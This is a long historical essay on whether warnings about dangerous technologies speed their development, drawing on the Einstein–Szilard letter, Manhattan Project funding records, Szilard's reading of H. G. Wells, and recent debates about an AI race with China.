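# When Fear of a Technology Speeds Its Development: Historical Precedents and the Case of AI

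## The claim that warnings speed up the technology they warn about

People who warn that a technology is dangerous usually want less of it, or better control over it. Some episodes of the twentieth century suggest that their warnings can instead lead to more of it, sooner. In the best-known case, the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt, in a letter dated August 1939, that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Six years later the United States had built and used one, and Germany had not. Writers have told similar stories about Cold War missiles, Soviet biological weapons, laboratory work on epidemics, and software flaws that governments keep secret for their own use. The claim now interests people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI), who have reason to ask whether their own warnings are hastening what they fear.

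A warning, in this debate, is a public or private statement that a technology could do great harm, made to change what others do. Acceleration means that the technology arrives earlier, or in greater quantity, than it would have without the warning. Claims of acceleration are difficult to establish mainly because they depend on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened without one thing, such as a letter. A sprint is a crash programme that takes a large share of a nation's resources to be first. Restraint is a decision to delay, limit or give up a technology that one could have pursued.

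### Belfield's two races

Haydn Belfield's essay *Are you really in a race?* (2022) states the claim in a strong form. Belfield, a researcher on existential risk at Cambridge, took two cases. One is the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb. The other is the American build-up of intercontinental missiles between 1957 and 1962, which experts urged because they believed in a Soviet lead, the "missile gap". In both, he argues, some of the ablest and best-intentioned people of their generation became convinced that they were racing an expansionist totalitarian state. They pressed for a sprint and then worked on it. But the rival was not sprinting. On Belfield's dates, Hitler decided against a large bomb programme in June 1942, and the Soviet leadership decided against a missile build-up in 1958. So the main effect of the American sprints was to bring the weapons forward, the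 bomb by perhaps a decade and the missiles by around five years. (His yardstick for a sprint is spending that reaches 0.4 percent of gross domestic product in the peak year, as the Manhattan Project's did.)

The argument does not depend on anyone having been foolish or cynical, which is a large part of its strength. Szilard had kept the idea of a nuclear chain reaction secret for six years before 1939, and he opposed nuclear weapons for decades after the war. Belfield grants that the scientists were arguably right to back the bomb, given what they knew. In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he and Christian Ruhl went further and called them "surely right" for 1942. They also borrow a distinction from the political scientist Charles Glaser, who calls arming "suboptimal" when a build-up fits badly with a state's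 actual security situation. By that definition, a sprint based on a mistake about the rival is not necessarily suboptimal, and many sprints involve no mistake at all. But if careful people with decent motives and reasonable beliefs can speed up a weapon that no rival was about to build, then care and decent motives will not protect the next group that thinks it is in a race from doing the same.

Learning that a rival has no programme may do little to stop a sprint to build a technology. Belfield notes that Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to resign from the Manhattan Project after learning, in late 1944, that there was no German programme to deter. Belfield concludes that stopping a sprint is probably harder than not starting one.

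Racing when no rival is racing can also harm the country that wins. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, supposes that secrets leak faster the further ahead a country gets, perhaps because nobody can keep more than about one generation of weapons hidden. Under that assumption, a country that is already well ahead gains little lasting lead by hurrying, and both it and its rivals get more destructive weapons sooner. Consistent with this, Belfield attributes the Soviet Union's success in catching up within four years of the war to spying on the Manhattan Project.

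The estimates of a decade and five years are the weakest part of Belfield's argument. He offers them as plausible guesses, and they assume that Washington would not have rushed to build the bomb unless scientists had lobbied and volunteered, and that it would have struggled to justify such spending in peacetime. Both assumptions seem reasonable, but neither yields a number of years. In the discussion under the essay, Belfield himself added that the United States did very little between 1939 and 1941, when British research pushed it to do more. That makes it harder to attribute the bomb to the 1939 letter. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI, reports that Katja Grace's 2015 study of Szilard's efforts found at best limited or ambiguous success. Grace was judging his attempts to prevent a catastrophe, not his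 effect on the bomb's timing, but it would be surprising if someone with so little clear influence had brought the bomb forward by ten years.

### Three claims that travel together

The statement "The scientists' warning gave us the bomb" combines three claims that can each be true without the others. The explicit claim is that a warning caused a programme to start. The implied claims are that fear kept the programme going and that the weapon arrived earlier as a result.

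A warning can start a weapons programme without making the weapon arrive any sooner. Suppose a chemist writes to her government that a neighbouring country may be developing a new poison gas. The government opens a laboratory at the start of year one, citing her letter in the minutes as the reason. The laboratory needs two years to work out the process, but production also requires a solvent that nobody can make in bulk until the end of year four, when a factory already under construction for the dye industry opens. Without the letter, a general who reads the same journals would have got the laboratory opened at the start of year three. The chemists would then have finished their work at the end of year four, just as the factory opened, so the gas would have been available at the same time.

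If the laboratory's early orders had instead persuaded the dye company to finish its factory a year sooner, the letter would have brought the gas forward by a year. To judge whether a warning sped up a technology, we need to know which step was holding it up and whether the warning shortened that step, not just who wrote to whom.

Fear can sustain a programme that no warning started. A war already under way or a rival's satellite passing overhead is enough to start one. In other cases, a warning starts a programme, and contracts and careers keep it going after the fear has gone. Belfield describes something like this in the Soviet biological weapons programme, where a large military and industrial complex had a stake in further growth. The difference between starting a programme and sustaining it matters when reading Belfield's own evidence. Much of what he quotes concerns the state of mind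 of people already inside a programme, particularly the passages from the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who worked on nuclear planning during the missile build-up. These quotations are good evidence that fear drove those people, but much weaker evidence of when the weapons would have come if they had been calmer.

### Warnings about the technology and warnings about who gets it first

A warning that a device could destroy a city can give everyone a reason to hold back, while a warning that an enemy may get it first can give one's own side a reason to hurry. Szilard acted on both concerns in turn. He kept quiet about the chain reaction while he thought it was dangerous in anyone's hands, then pressed for American work once scientists in Germany had split a heavy nucleus and he believed Hitler might build a bomb first.

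Both of Belfield's main cases concern fear of a rival, so his essay supports only the claim that warnings about who will get a technology first can speed up its development. This is narrower than the thesis people often take from it. The essay offers little on the effect of warning only that a technology endangers everyone.

That second sort of speech can also do harm, though, and Bostrom has terms for how. He uses "information hazard" for a risk that comes from spreading true information. One kind is the "idea hazard", where a capable developer needs only the general idea to work out the details alone. Sometimes it is enough to show that a thing is possible. Another is the "attention hazard", where the facts were already available to everyone, but an adversary learns from public discussion which of countless possibilities deserves effort. A country that debates its defences against engineered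 viruses, for instance, also advertises viruses as promising weapons. Bostrom allows that even the study of existential risk might do more harm than good, though he would like to think that on balance it helps. He does not try to measure how often such harm occurs.

In arguments about AI, warnings about losing control of the technology and warnings about being overtaken by a rival often lead to each other, so a warning about AI can become a case for building it faster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) treats being overtaken by a rival, losing control of AI, and war between the powers as separate dangers. It argues that racing to avoid being overtaken leaves less time and money for the safety work that would keep the systems under control. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, shared the worry about control but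 argued in 2024 that the United States should race, because it could later use a healthy lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan rests on many assumptions, including that China would not attack first and that Washington, once ahead, would care enough about safety to give up part of its lead.

Belfield worried that AI researchers would come to believe in an "AGI gap" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people) and lend their authority to a sprint that would cost, by his yardstick, about $84 billion a year. Part of this happened in 2024, when a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China, the rival, is racing to superintelligence, at least in public. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance,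 as saying that the race story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the American fear to a 2017 Chinese government plan and reports that technology companies soon used it to fend off regulation.

Public talk of a race also reaches the rival, a problem Szilard did not face when he helped write a private letter. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if this story becomes widely accepted. In an earlier paper, *Against racing to AGI* (2025), two of them, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, accept that racing might be justified against an opponent who is certain to race. But they think such certainty is implausible, and add that one side's conduct influences the other's. If they are right, a warning that a rival is racing could be false when first given but become true within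 a few years.

Whether warnings speed up AI is a practical question for the people who give them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a decade of safety warnings and reports a fear among American laboratories and policymakers that slowing down alone would let China take the lead. Some warnings now come from people who build AI. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki says that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. An older example also links alarm about AI to its development. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) reports that Yudkowsky, who became a leading pessimist about AI, inspired a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind and helped connect it with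 the investor Peter Thiel. Someone in Pachocki's position has to decide what to say and to whom. If talk of rivals does the damage, he can warn about the systems without mentioning China. If merely saying that powerful AI is near attracts money and competitors, even that warning could backfire. And if warnings seldom change the timing, staying silent would give up a chance of restraint without any benefit.

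### What would count as evidence

Nobody can rerun 1939 without the letter. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argues that without such reruns, an analyst has only two ways to test whether one event caused another. The analyst can imagine the supposed cause away and ask whether the effect would still have followed, or can look for real cases that resemble the original but lack the cause. The first method is weak because it is hard to know with confidence what would have happened. The second can lead the analyst to credit the wrong cause, because the real cases may differ in some other respect that produced the outcome.

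In *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, Levy warns of "counterfactuals of convenience", which people construct to support a conclusion they already prefer, and asks that a counterfactual begin from a clearly specified and plausible alternative world. Belfield specifies one when pressed. In it, the United States behaves like the other major powers of the time and declines to spend 0.4 percent of its output on a bomb in the middle of a total war. That is clear enough, but it removes the rush to build the bomb, and testing whether warnings speed up a technology requires removing the warning. Removing the warning would have prevented the rush only if no one else would have persuaded Roosevelt to build the bomb.

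The date of a decision helps show whether a warning caused it. If money moved soon after a warning, the officials who moved it cited the warning, and nothing else of importance reached them in between, then the warning is a good candidate for the cause. If two years went by and a different report arrived in the meantime, the later report is the more likely cause. Checking an estimate of the rival's progress against the facts can show whether the fear was accurate, but not whether it affected the timing.

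Cases collected because a warning backfired cannot show how often warnings backfire, however many cases there are. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes retested the arguments of three well-regarded studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to outcome, and reached different conclusions each time. When a reader raised this problem with Belfield, he agreed that his essay would be inadequate as proof of a general pattern and said he meant it as a cautionary tale.

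Different kinds of evidence on the precedents are useful for different questions. Official records supply the dates and the money, but officials rarely wrote down what they would have done otherwise. Participants' accounts are the best source on motive, though hindsight distorts them more than the other sources. Comparing intelligence estimates with later counts shows how far the estimates were wrong and in which direction. Archives and captured papers, where they survive, can show what the rival was doing and why. Laboratory and incident records help establish whether work meant to protect against a hazard created or released it. Formal models help identify the conditions under which a warning would set off a race, but not whether those conditions held. Learning when warnings work as intended requires a comparison that includes cases of restraint. For AI, there are company documents, testimony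 and policy papers, but no later count yet against which to check what Americans believe about China.

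## What official records show about the Einstein–Szilard letter

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn found that uranium atoms can split, a process called fission. A neutron (one of the particles in an atom's core) strikes a uranium nucleus and splits it, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. If those neutrons split further nuclei, which release neutrons of their own, the result is a chain reaction. A controlled chain reaction can run a power station, while a bomb uses a runaway chain reaction in the right material. That material is hard to get because only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the variety that splits most readily, and it is chemically identical to the rest.

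Within months of Hahn publishing his finding, physicists in several countries saw its military potential. The American government left an unusually full record of what it did next. Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it released an official account by the physicist Henry Smyth, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945). Known as the Smyth Report, it gives dates and sums of money for most of the steps.

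Smyth's account of dealings with the government begins before the letter. In March 1939 George Pegram, a physicist at Columbia University, telephoned the Navy Department and arranged for his colleague Enrico Fermi to explain the new research. The Navy expressed interest and asked to hear of any progress. Nor was Einstein the first to bring fission to the President's attention, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*

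### A letter and $6,000

Szilard drafted most of the letter and Einstein signed it. In the two-page *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR* (1939), Einstein says that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium looks almost certain in the near future. He calls a bomb conceivable, "though much less certain". He writes that a bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port, but that it might be too heavy for an aircraft.

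Einstein then asks for rather little. He suggests that Roosevelt might choose someone he trusts, perhaps in an unofficial role, to stay in touch with the physicists and keep government departments informed. This person would also look for a supply of uranium ore and speed up the experiments by finding money from private donors if the universities ran short. Einstein does not propose that the United States build a bomb. He mentions Germany only in the last paragraph, where he reports that it has stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it seized and that the son of a senior German official is attached to a Berlin institute where scientists are repeating the American work.

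Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, agreed to carry the letter. He had it by 15 August, according to Ruzza's *Dawn of a Thousand Sun*, but war broke out in Europe and he did not get his meeting until 11 October. On 19 October, in *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein* (1939), Roosevelt told Einstein that he had found the material "of such import" that he had convened a board to investigate. This board, the Uranium Committee, consisted of Lyman Briggs, the director of the Bureau of Standards, and one officer each from the Army and the Navy. It met on 21 October, and Szilard and his fellow Hungarian physicists Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller attended. Given the short interval and Roosevelt's own explanation, there is little doubt that the letter and Sachs's visit led to the committee's creation.

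The committee then did very little. On 1 November it told Roosevelt that atomic power and an atomic bomb were both possible, and recommended buying 50 tons of uranium oxide and 4 tons of graphite. Graphite is a form of carbon that slows neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium-235. By February 1940 the Army and Navy had supplied $6,000.

The committee, which had been set up in response to a warning about Germany, next met on 28 April 1940. By then its members had heard that a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin was working on uranium. Einstein had reported much the same in a second letter in March, printed in *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997). Smyth writes that the members generally felt the work should go faster, but they made no definite recommendation and waited for a measurement on carbon from Columbia. Einstein and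 Sachs were also still thinking on a modest scale. That same week Einstein wrote in support of Sachs's idea for a nonprofit organisation whose trustees would raise money from the government or from private donors.

In June 1940 a group of advisers asked for about $140,000. That month Roosevelt placed the committee under the new National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), run by the engineer Vannevar Bush. The first contract, $40,000 for Columbia, came in November, thirteen months after Sachs's visit. Until then the government had made only what Smyth called "very small expenditures", such as about $3,200 for graphite and cadmium.

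By November 1941 the NDRC had approved sixteen uranium projects totaling about $300,000. Smyth points out that the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which worked on radar, had a budget of several million dollars by then. So the U.S. government was funding new military science before it entered the war, but it was not yet spending much on uranium.

A May 1941 review by a National Academy of Sciences committee, chaired by the physicist Arthur Compton, helps explain why. *Report of the Uranium Committee* (1941) listed three possible military uses, with bombs last. Aircraft might scatter radioactive material over enemy territory, though not before 1943, a reactor might power ships and submarines, and bombs were unlikely before 1945. Compton still wanted a much stronger effort over the next six months, because the country "must not risk giving an enemy nation the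 advantage" of being first. This warning about a rival, sent by some of the country's leading scientists to officials who could act on it, helped bring an appropriation of $267,000 in July.

### The report from Britain

British work on a bomb had begun separately. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb made of nearly pure uranium-235 would need far less material than physicists had supposed. They reported this in a secret memorandum to the British government, which set up a committee, code-named MAUD, to investigate. In July 1941 the committee concluded that such a bomb could be built in time to affect the war.

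The British also recognised before the Americans that a bomb has to use fast neutrons. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, explains that a bomb relying on slowed neutrons would fizzle, because the heat would push the uranium apart before most of it had split. He writes that the American programme did not consider this problem for two years, until the British pointed it out. Compton's report of May 1941 fits his account, as it describes the chain reaction entirely in terms of slowed neutrons.

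It is less clear how the British conclusion reached American decision-makers. According to Ord, the British sent their report to Briggs, who filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian in the British programme, flew to the United States in the summer of 1941 to find out why nobody had answered. He told the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence about the results, and they pressed the case in Washington.

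Smyth mentions Oliphant in a single sentence. He says that Bush and James Conant, the chemist who now ran the NDRC under Bush, informally saw a draft of the British report that summer, and that Conant received the official copy on 3 October. Both versions may be true, since Briggs could have kept the report from his own scientists without keeping it from Bush. But if Smyth is right, Oliphant may have contributed more by stirring up the physicists who then lobbied Bush than by telling Bush anything new. Smyth was writing for the government, though, and had little reason to dwell on a mislaid report.

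Conant's change of mind best shows how the British work took effect. He had wanted to shelve uranium research for the rest of the war. But in September 1941, after his colleagues had shown him plans for a definite weapon, he said, "If such a weapon is going to be made, we must do it first," as quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Moving Forward* (2014).

On 9 October 1941 Bush met Roosevelt and Vice-President Henry Wallace. He summarised the British findings, went over the likely cost and duration, and stressed how uncertain it all was. Roosevelt agreed to a broader programme, with money from a special source and a full exchange of information with Britain. He limited discussion of general policy to six people. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb's making, he told Bush to move as fast as possible but not to go beyond research and development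 without his permission. The decision came two days short of two years after Sachs delivered the letter and two months before Pearl Harbor, so America's entry into the war cannot explain it.

The decision to build the bomb came after Pearl Harbor. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), a Congressional Research Service report, dates Roosevelt's tentative approval to January 1942. In March, Bush wrote to Roosevelt that the country might already be in a race with its enemies (*Bush-FDR Letter*, 1942). Two days later, Roosevelt wrote to Bush that time was "very much of the essence" (*Memo to Bush*, 1942). In September, the Army put Leslie Groves in charge, and the project received a high priority rating for supplies. In December, Bush asked for at least $315 million (*Present Status and Future Program*, 1942), and Roosevelt gave his final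 approval.

### Following the money

Spending is a fairly good test of when a government became serious.

| Date or period | Federal money for uranium work |
|---|---|
| October 1939 to October 1940 | $6,000 allotted, only part of it spent |
| By November 1941 | about $300,000 approved |
| By September 1942 | about $15 million spent |
| September 1942 to August 1945 | about $1.8 billion spent |

The last two rows come from Ord, who dates America's major commitment from September 1942, when Groves took over. By his figures, the programme spent more than a hundred times as much in the next three years as in the previous three. Smyth's figure for November 1941 also suggests an earlier turning point. If the government had approved only $300,000 by then, some 98 percent of the $15 million came in the next ten months, after Bush had taken the British findings to Roosevelt. The two years before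 November 1941 account for less than 0.02 percent of the final cost.

Sources disagree about how large the effort was at its peak. Belfield put it at 0.4 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). Ord gives the same figure in one place and "about a two-thousandth", or 0.05 percent, in another. The lower figure must be a slip. Ord puts the total cost at $1.83 billion and the share that fell in 1944 at 51 percent, or about $930 million. American GDP that year was $224.4 billion in DBnomics' *Gross domestic product* series, which makes the peak share 0.42 percent.

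The Congressional Research Service also gives 0.4 percent but puts the peak in 1946, which looks wrong. Its total for 1942 to 1946 is $2.2 billion. Brookings, in *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, counts $1.89 billion by the end of 1945 and puts the highest spending in 1944. That leaves about $300 million for 1946, far below the 1944 figure.

So Belfield's criterion for a sprint holds. The sum was still small compared with the rest of the war effort. Ord calculates that the entire bomb programme cost as much as nine days of American war spending.

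The spending also suggests what delayed the bomb. In *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), Wellerstein calculates that about 80 percent of the money went to the plants that produced the bomb materials, uranium-235 and plutonium. Building and running those plants probably determined when the first bomb was ready, and work on them could not start until Roosevelt approved production in 1942. An earlier warning would have produced an earlier bomb only if it had led to earlier approval or made the plants quicker to build.

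### How much the letter mattered

Many accounts still treat the letter as the start of the bomb. The US National Archives' teaching page for the *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt* credits it with launching what became the Manhattan Project. In *The "Einstein Letter"*, the historian Michael Stoff (2011) writes that it was persuasive enough to begin the steps that led to the project, and calls it "nothing less than a master plan" for that project. The claim that the letter began the process is defensible, since a committee followed and its work continued under other names. Calling it a master plan is hard to reconcile with the text, which doesn't mention factories for separating uranium, the Army, or a decision to make a weapon.

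Wellerstein thinks the bomb would have arrived at about the same time without the letter, a case he made most fully in Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014). He argues that Sachs knew about fission, was already steering Roosevelt towards it, and used the letter as a final excuse to get the President's attention. If no committee had been set up in 1939, a similar one would have formed elsewhere in the government, perhaps at the Naval Research Laboratory, and certainly by the time the NDRC was created. The 1939 committee was meant to find out whether a bomb or a reactor was feasible in the current war. By about 1941 the Americans had concluded that reactors probably were feasible, but that bombs were probably too difficult to justify the effort. The real push came from Britain, after which Bush staged "something of a coup" and took fission research away from the committee.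 Wellerstein admits that this is speculative, and that his readings are stronger than those historians usually offer.

Grace reached a similar conclusion in her 2015 study of Szilard, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's summary in *New report*, the letter prompted the committee, but the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration. Her conclusion is not fully independent of Wellerstein's, because her study cites the interview with him.

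The dates and sums mostly support the view that the letter made little difference. If Wellerstein is right that the NDRC would have taken up uranium anyway, the letter led the government to form a committee at most eight months early, in October 1939 instead of June 1940. During those eight months the government allotted $6,000. Even Ruzza, who believes the letter did set events going, "although in slow motion", doubts that this particular letter was essential. Szilard and Einstein had tried to recruit the aviator Charles Lindbergh as another courier, and gave up only when they heard him make an isolationist speech on the radio. Ruzza thinks Szilard would have reached Roosevelt one way or another.

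There is still something to say for the letter. Wellerstein himself suggests that the committee may have kept some scientists on uranium who would otherwise have gone into other war work. Compton's report makes this less likely. Most of the physicists and chemists then working on fission at Columbia and Chicago, he wrote, did not have the qualifications for important posts in other defence projects. (He was asking for money at the time, and had a motive to play down any competition for talent.)

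The Uranium Committee's purchase of graphite, one of its first, is harder to dismiss. In May 1940, Sachs reported that graphite absorbed fewer neutrons than the Columbia physicists had feared. Ord notes that British and German scientists measured this absorption incorrectly and gave up on graphite, and that the Germans never returned to it. Graphite reactors later made the plutonium for the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. If the committee's money sped up the graphite measurement, the letter helped advance the plutonium route, one of the two routes to a bomb.

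If the Einstein–Szilard letter accelerated anything, it may have been the growth of the early arsenal more than the arrival of the first bomb. The United States pursued the uranium and plutonium routes at the same time and, by Ord's account, finished the first bomb of each kind within three days of each other. Slower progress on plutonium would probably have left the date of the uranium bomb about the same. But there would have been fewer bombs, because the uranium process cost about three times as much and yielded less.

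The government helped make the letter famous. Wellerstein reports that many early copies of the Smyth Report the government gave out had a copy of the letter tucked inside. The public saw Einstein as a genius and a pacifist, so his signature made the bomb easier to defend. Smyth's own text mentions the letter only in passing, saying that Sachs was "supported by a letter from Einstein".

Einstein had already made this claim himself in March 1945, when he wrote to Roosevelt again and reminded him that he had "started the Government's activity in this field" by appointing a committee in response to the first letter. Szilard had drafted this letter too, and was trying to get a hearing for his views on policy. Roosevelt died before the letter reached him.

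### The British were afraid of Germany too

Fear of Germany may still have had a substantial effect on when the bomb came. Frisch and Peierls warned in their memorandum that Germany might already be developing the weapon, and argued that the best response would be to have one too. Ord names fear of a German monopoly as a key motive for setting up both the British and American programmes, although German work turned out to be far behind. The route that Wellerstein credits with the real push therefore also began with a warning from refugee physicists about Hitler.

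Writers who credit Einstein and writers who debunk him can both overlook the other warnings from scientists. Without his letter, there would still have been the British memorandum, Oliphant's journey, and Compton's plea not to let an enemy get the bomb first. Wellerstein's argument is persuasive about the letter, but judging whether frightened scientists hastened the bomb requires imagining events without any of these warnings. It is much less obvious that the United States would then have had a bomb by August 1945.

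The two warnings differed in the technical case that came with them. Einstein could offer only the possibility of a bomb, which might not fit in an aircraft. The MAUD Committee had a method and judged that it would work in time. Evidence that a technology can be made to work, or a feasibility signal, can persuade people who have already heard a warning and done little about it. American officials heard about German uranium research in October 1939 and again in the spring of 1940, and they spent almost nothing. Conant changed his mind when he saw plans for a definite weapon, though the reason he gave was still rivalry. Most likely, fear led to little spending while the bomb looked remote, and evidence of feasibility then led an already fearful country to spend heavily.

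An estimate did not have to be accurate to influence American policy. Compton's estimate of 1945 at the earliest proved right, though only because of a crash programme, and it brought in a few hundred thousand dollars. British estimates were more optimistic and helped change American policy. By late 1942 Bush expected bombs around the turn of 1945 at a cost of $400 million, Wellerstein told Grace. They came about half a year late and cost five times as much. Roosevelt committed himself on a figure that was far too low, and it is impossible to know whether he would have hesitated at the true cost.

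Decision records are most useful for ruling out accounts that get the order of events wrong. They show that Roosevelt did not order a bomb upon reading Einstein's letter, and that he expanded the work before Pearl Harbor. They provide much less evidence about reasons. American officials feared Germany throughout, so the files cannot show how they would have treated the British findings in a world without Hitler. Smyth reports what Bush told the President on 9 October 1941 and what the President agreed to, but not what persuaded him. Roosevelt could have given the same instructions whether he was frightened of Germany, impressed by the British, or simply willing to let Bush spend a little more on research.

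## Participants' accounts of fiction that shaped their work

Where official files leave out people's motives, historians rely mostly on participants' own accounts, often given decades later. In his recollections, Szilard credited H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914) with showing him what atomic energy could do in a war. Some later writers go further and treat the novel, a warning about atomic weapons, as one of the causes of the bomb.

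### Wells's bomb

Wells got his physics from the chemist Frederick Soddy. Scientific American's *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time* (1914), a review from the year the novel came out, traces the novel's atomic bomb to Soddy's book *The Interpretation of Radium* (1909). Radioactive elements give off a great deal of energy in total, but too slowly to be of much use. Wells imagined that someone would learn to release it at will. In a passage that appears in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *H.G. Wells, “The World Set Free”*, a character says that a man could then carry in his hand enough energy to light a city for a year or fight a fleet of battleships.

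In the novel, scientists make the key discovery in 1933 and industry takes up atomic power. A world war follows in 1956, atomic bombs destroy the major cities, and the survivors set up a world government. The weapon is a uranium hand grenade that pilots drop from aircraft. It works by speeding up radioactive decay and "would continue to explode indefinitely", according to *Was H G Wells the first to think of the atom bomb?* (Ahmed, 2015). The book doesn't describe a chain reaction, and it could hardly have described one driven by neutrons, which were unknown in 1914.

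### The traffic light

Szilard read the novel in Berlin in 1932, when he was not yet working in nuclear physics. In *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968), edited from tapes after his death with his widow's help, he said that the book made "a very great impression" but that he took it as fiction and did not ask himself whether such things could happen. By September 1933, when he was a refugee in London, he had stopped thinking about it.

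Szilard said that a newspaper report of a speech by Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, set him thinking again. Rutherford had told a scientific meeting on 11 September that people who hoped to get power from transforming atoms were talking "moonshine". Szilard was pondering this as he walked around London, and while crossing the road at a traffic light he thought of the neutron, which Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick had discovered the year before. A neutron has no electric charge, so the nucleus does not repel it. Szilard reasoned that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it would sustain a chain reaction, but he had no idea which element that might be.

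Szilard did not claim to have got the idea of a nuclear chain reaction from Wells. It came from thinking about the newly discovered neutron, and from his irritation at Ernest Rutherford's public assurance that extracting useful energy from atoms was impossible. This counts against the view that only alarm can stimulate dangerous research, since a public reassurance prompted his.

Other people's accounts give the novel, or the bomb, a larger part. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *William Lanouette's Interview* (2014), Szilard's biographer says that meeting Wells in London first got Szilard thinking about atomic energy and atomic bombs, and that Szilard's first reaction to his own idea was "H. G. Wells, here we come." Hargittai writes in *Leo Szilard* that Szilard realised "to his horror" at the traffic light that the way to terrible bombs lay open. The *Reminiscences* don't mention a bomb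 in that scene, though Szilard did mention one in another telling. A review of Lanouette's biography in The New York Review of Books says instead that Szilard at first thought only of generating power.

### What Szilard wrote in 1934

There is some evidence from the time. Szilard applied for his first patent on the chain reaction on 12 March 1934. Five days later he sent some pages of *The World Set Free* to Sir Hugo Hirst, the head of Britain's General Electric Company. In the accompanying letter, which survives in Szilard's correspondence with the General Electric Company (1934), he recommended the opening of the chapter on the new source of energy and called the other parts of the book rather boring. "Of course, all this is moonshine," he wrote, but he added that the writers' forecast of industrial uses might turn out to be more accurate than the scientists'.

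This letter is better evidence than anything Szilard said later. It proves that he had Wells in mind within days of filing the patent, and the word "moonshine" suggests that Rutherford's remark still rankled. But the letter is about industrial power and does not mention bombs, perhaps only because Szilard was trying to interest an electrical manufacturer. Even so, the letter supports a weaker claim than the usual one. It shows that Wells had given Szilard a picture of what success would look like, and that Szilard used that picture to promote his idea.

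The evidence that Wells's novel made Szilard fearful comes from his later statements. In the *Reminiscences*, he said he wanted the patent kept secret because he knew what a chain reaction would mean, and he knew "because I had read H. G. Wells". English law allowed secrecy only if he assigned the patent to the government, so he gave it to the Admiralty, which sealed it in 1936. In a recording available from the American Institute of Physics, he also credited Wells's book with making him aware of the danger on the day in 1942 when the first reactor ran, which he told Fermi would go down as a black day in history. But when a correspondent asked about the patent in 1957, Szilard said he had wanted secrecy because he was convinced that a chain reaction could set off violent explosions. The passage of his reply printed in the *Reminiscences* does not mention Wells.

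Szilard may have had a second, compatible motive. Wellerstein suggested to Grace that a secret patent was a way of getting attention, because security officials and technical experts would have to examine the idea and might then fund research. Szilard was less secretive than Belfield's account of six silent years implies. He talked about the chain reaction to several physicists and asked the chemist Chaim Weizmann to find £2,000 for experiments. According to Lanouette, he also told the British Army that he had a weapon that would make warfare obsolete, and the Army thanked him.

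### Five years with nothing to show

None of this produced any money. Weizmann tried to raise the £2,000 and failed. The physicist Patrick Blackett told Szilard that he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England, though he might in Russia. Such doubts were reasonable. Wellerstein points out that the patent assumed a nuclear process nobody had observed, and that some of the reactions Szilard proposed would have released no energy at all. Szilard tested beryllium and later indium, and neither worked. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A few weeks later he heard that Hahn had split uranium, and he cabled to cancel his letter.

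Meanwhile another physicist had reached the same idea. Ord reports that Lev Landau thought of a neutron chain reaction independently in the Soviet Union in 1934, and mentioned it to Rudolf Peierls, who later helped to start the British bomb programme. Ord knows of nobody else who thought of it before 1939. But once the news of fission was out, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California all saw the possibility within about a week. Szilard was in bed with a cold at the time. (He blamed the weather in Princeton, and his failure to notice that his host had left a pair of galoshes in a drawer.)

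This nearly settles the question of timing. Suppose Szilard had never read the novel and would never have thought of a chain reaction without it, which is a stronger claim than he made. The idea would still have occurred to at least three other people in early 1939. Progress depended on the discovery of fission, which neither Wells nor Szilard's patent hastened. Wellerstein allows only that the patent kept Szilard interested in the subject, so that he was better prepared than anyone else when news of fission came.

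Several people had the idea but reacted to it differently, and a novel might have contributed to that difference. When Szilard asked for secrecy in early 1939, Fermi replied "Nuts!" Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about ten percent and called that remote. Isidor Rabi, a colleague at Columbia, objected that ten percent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down the possibility and to Szilard meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

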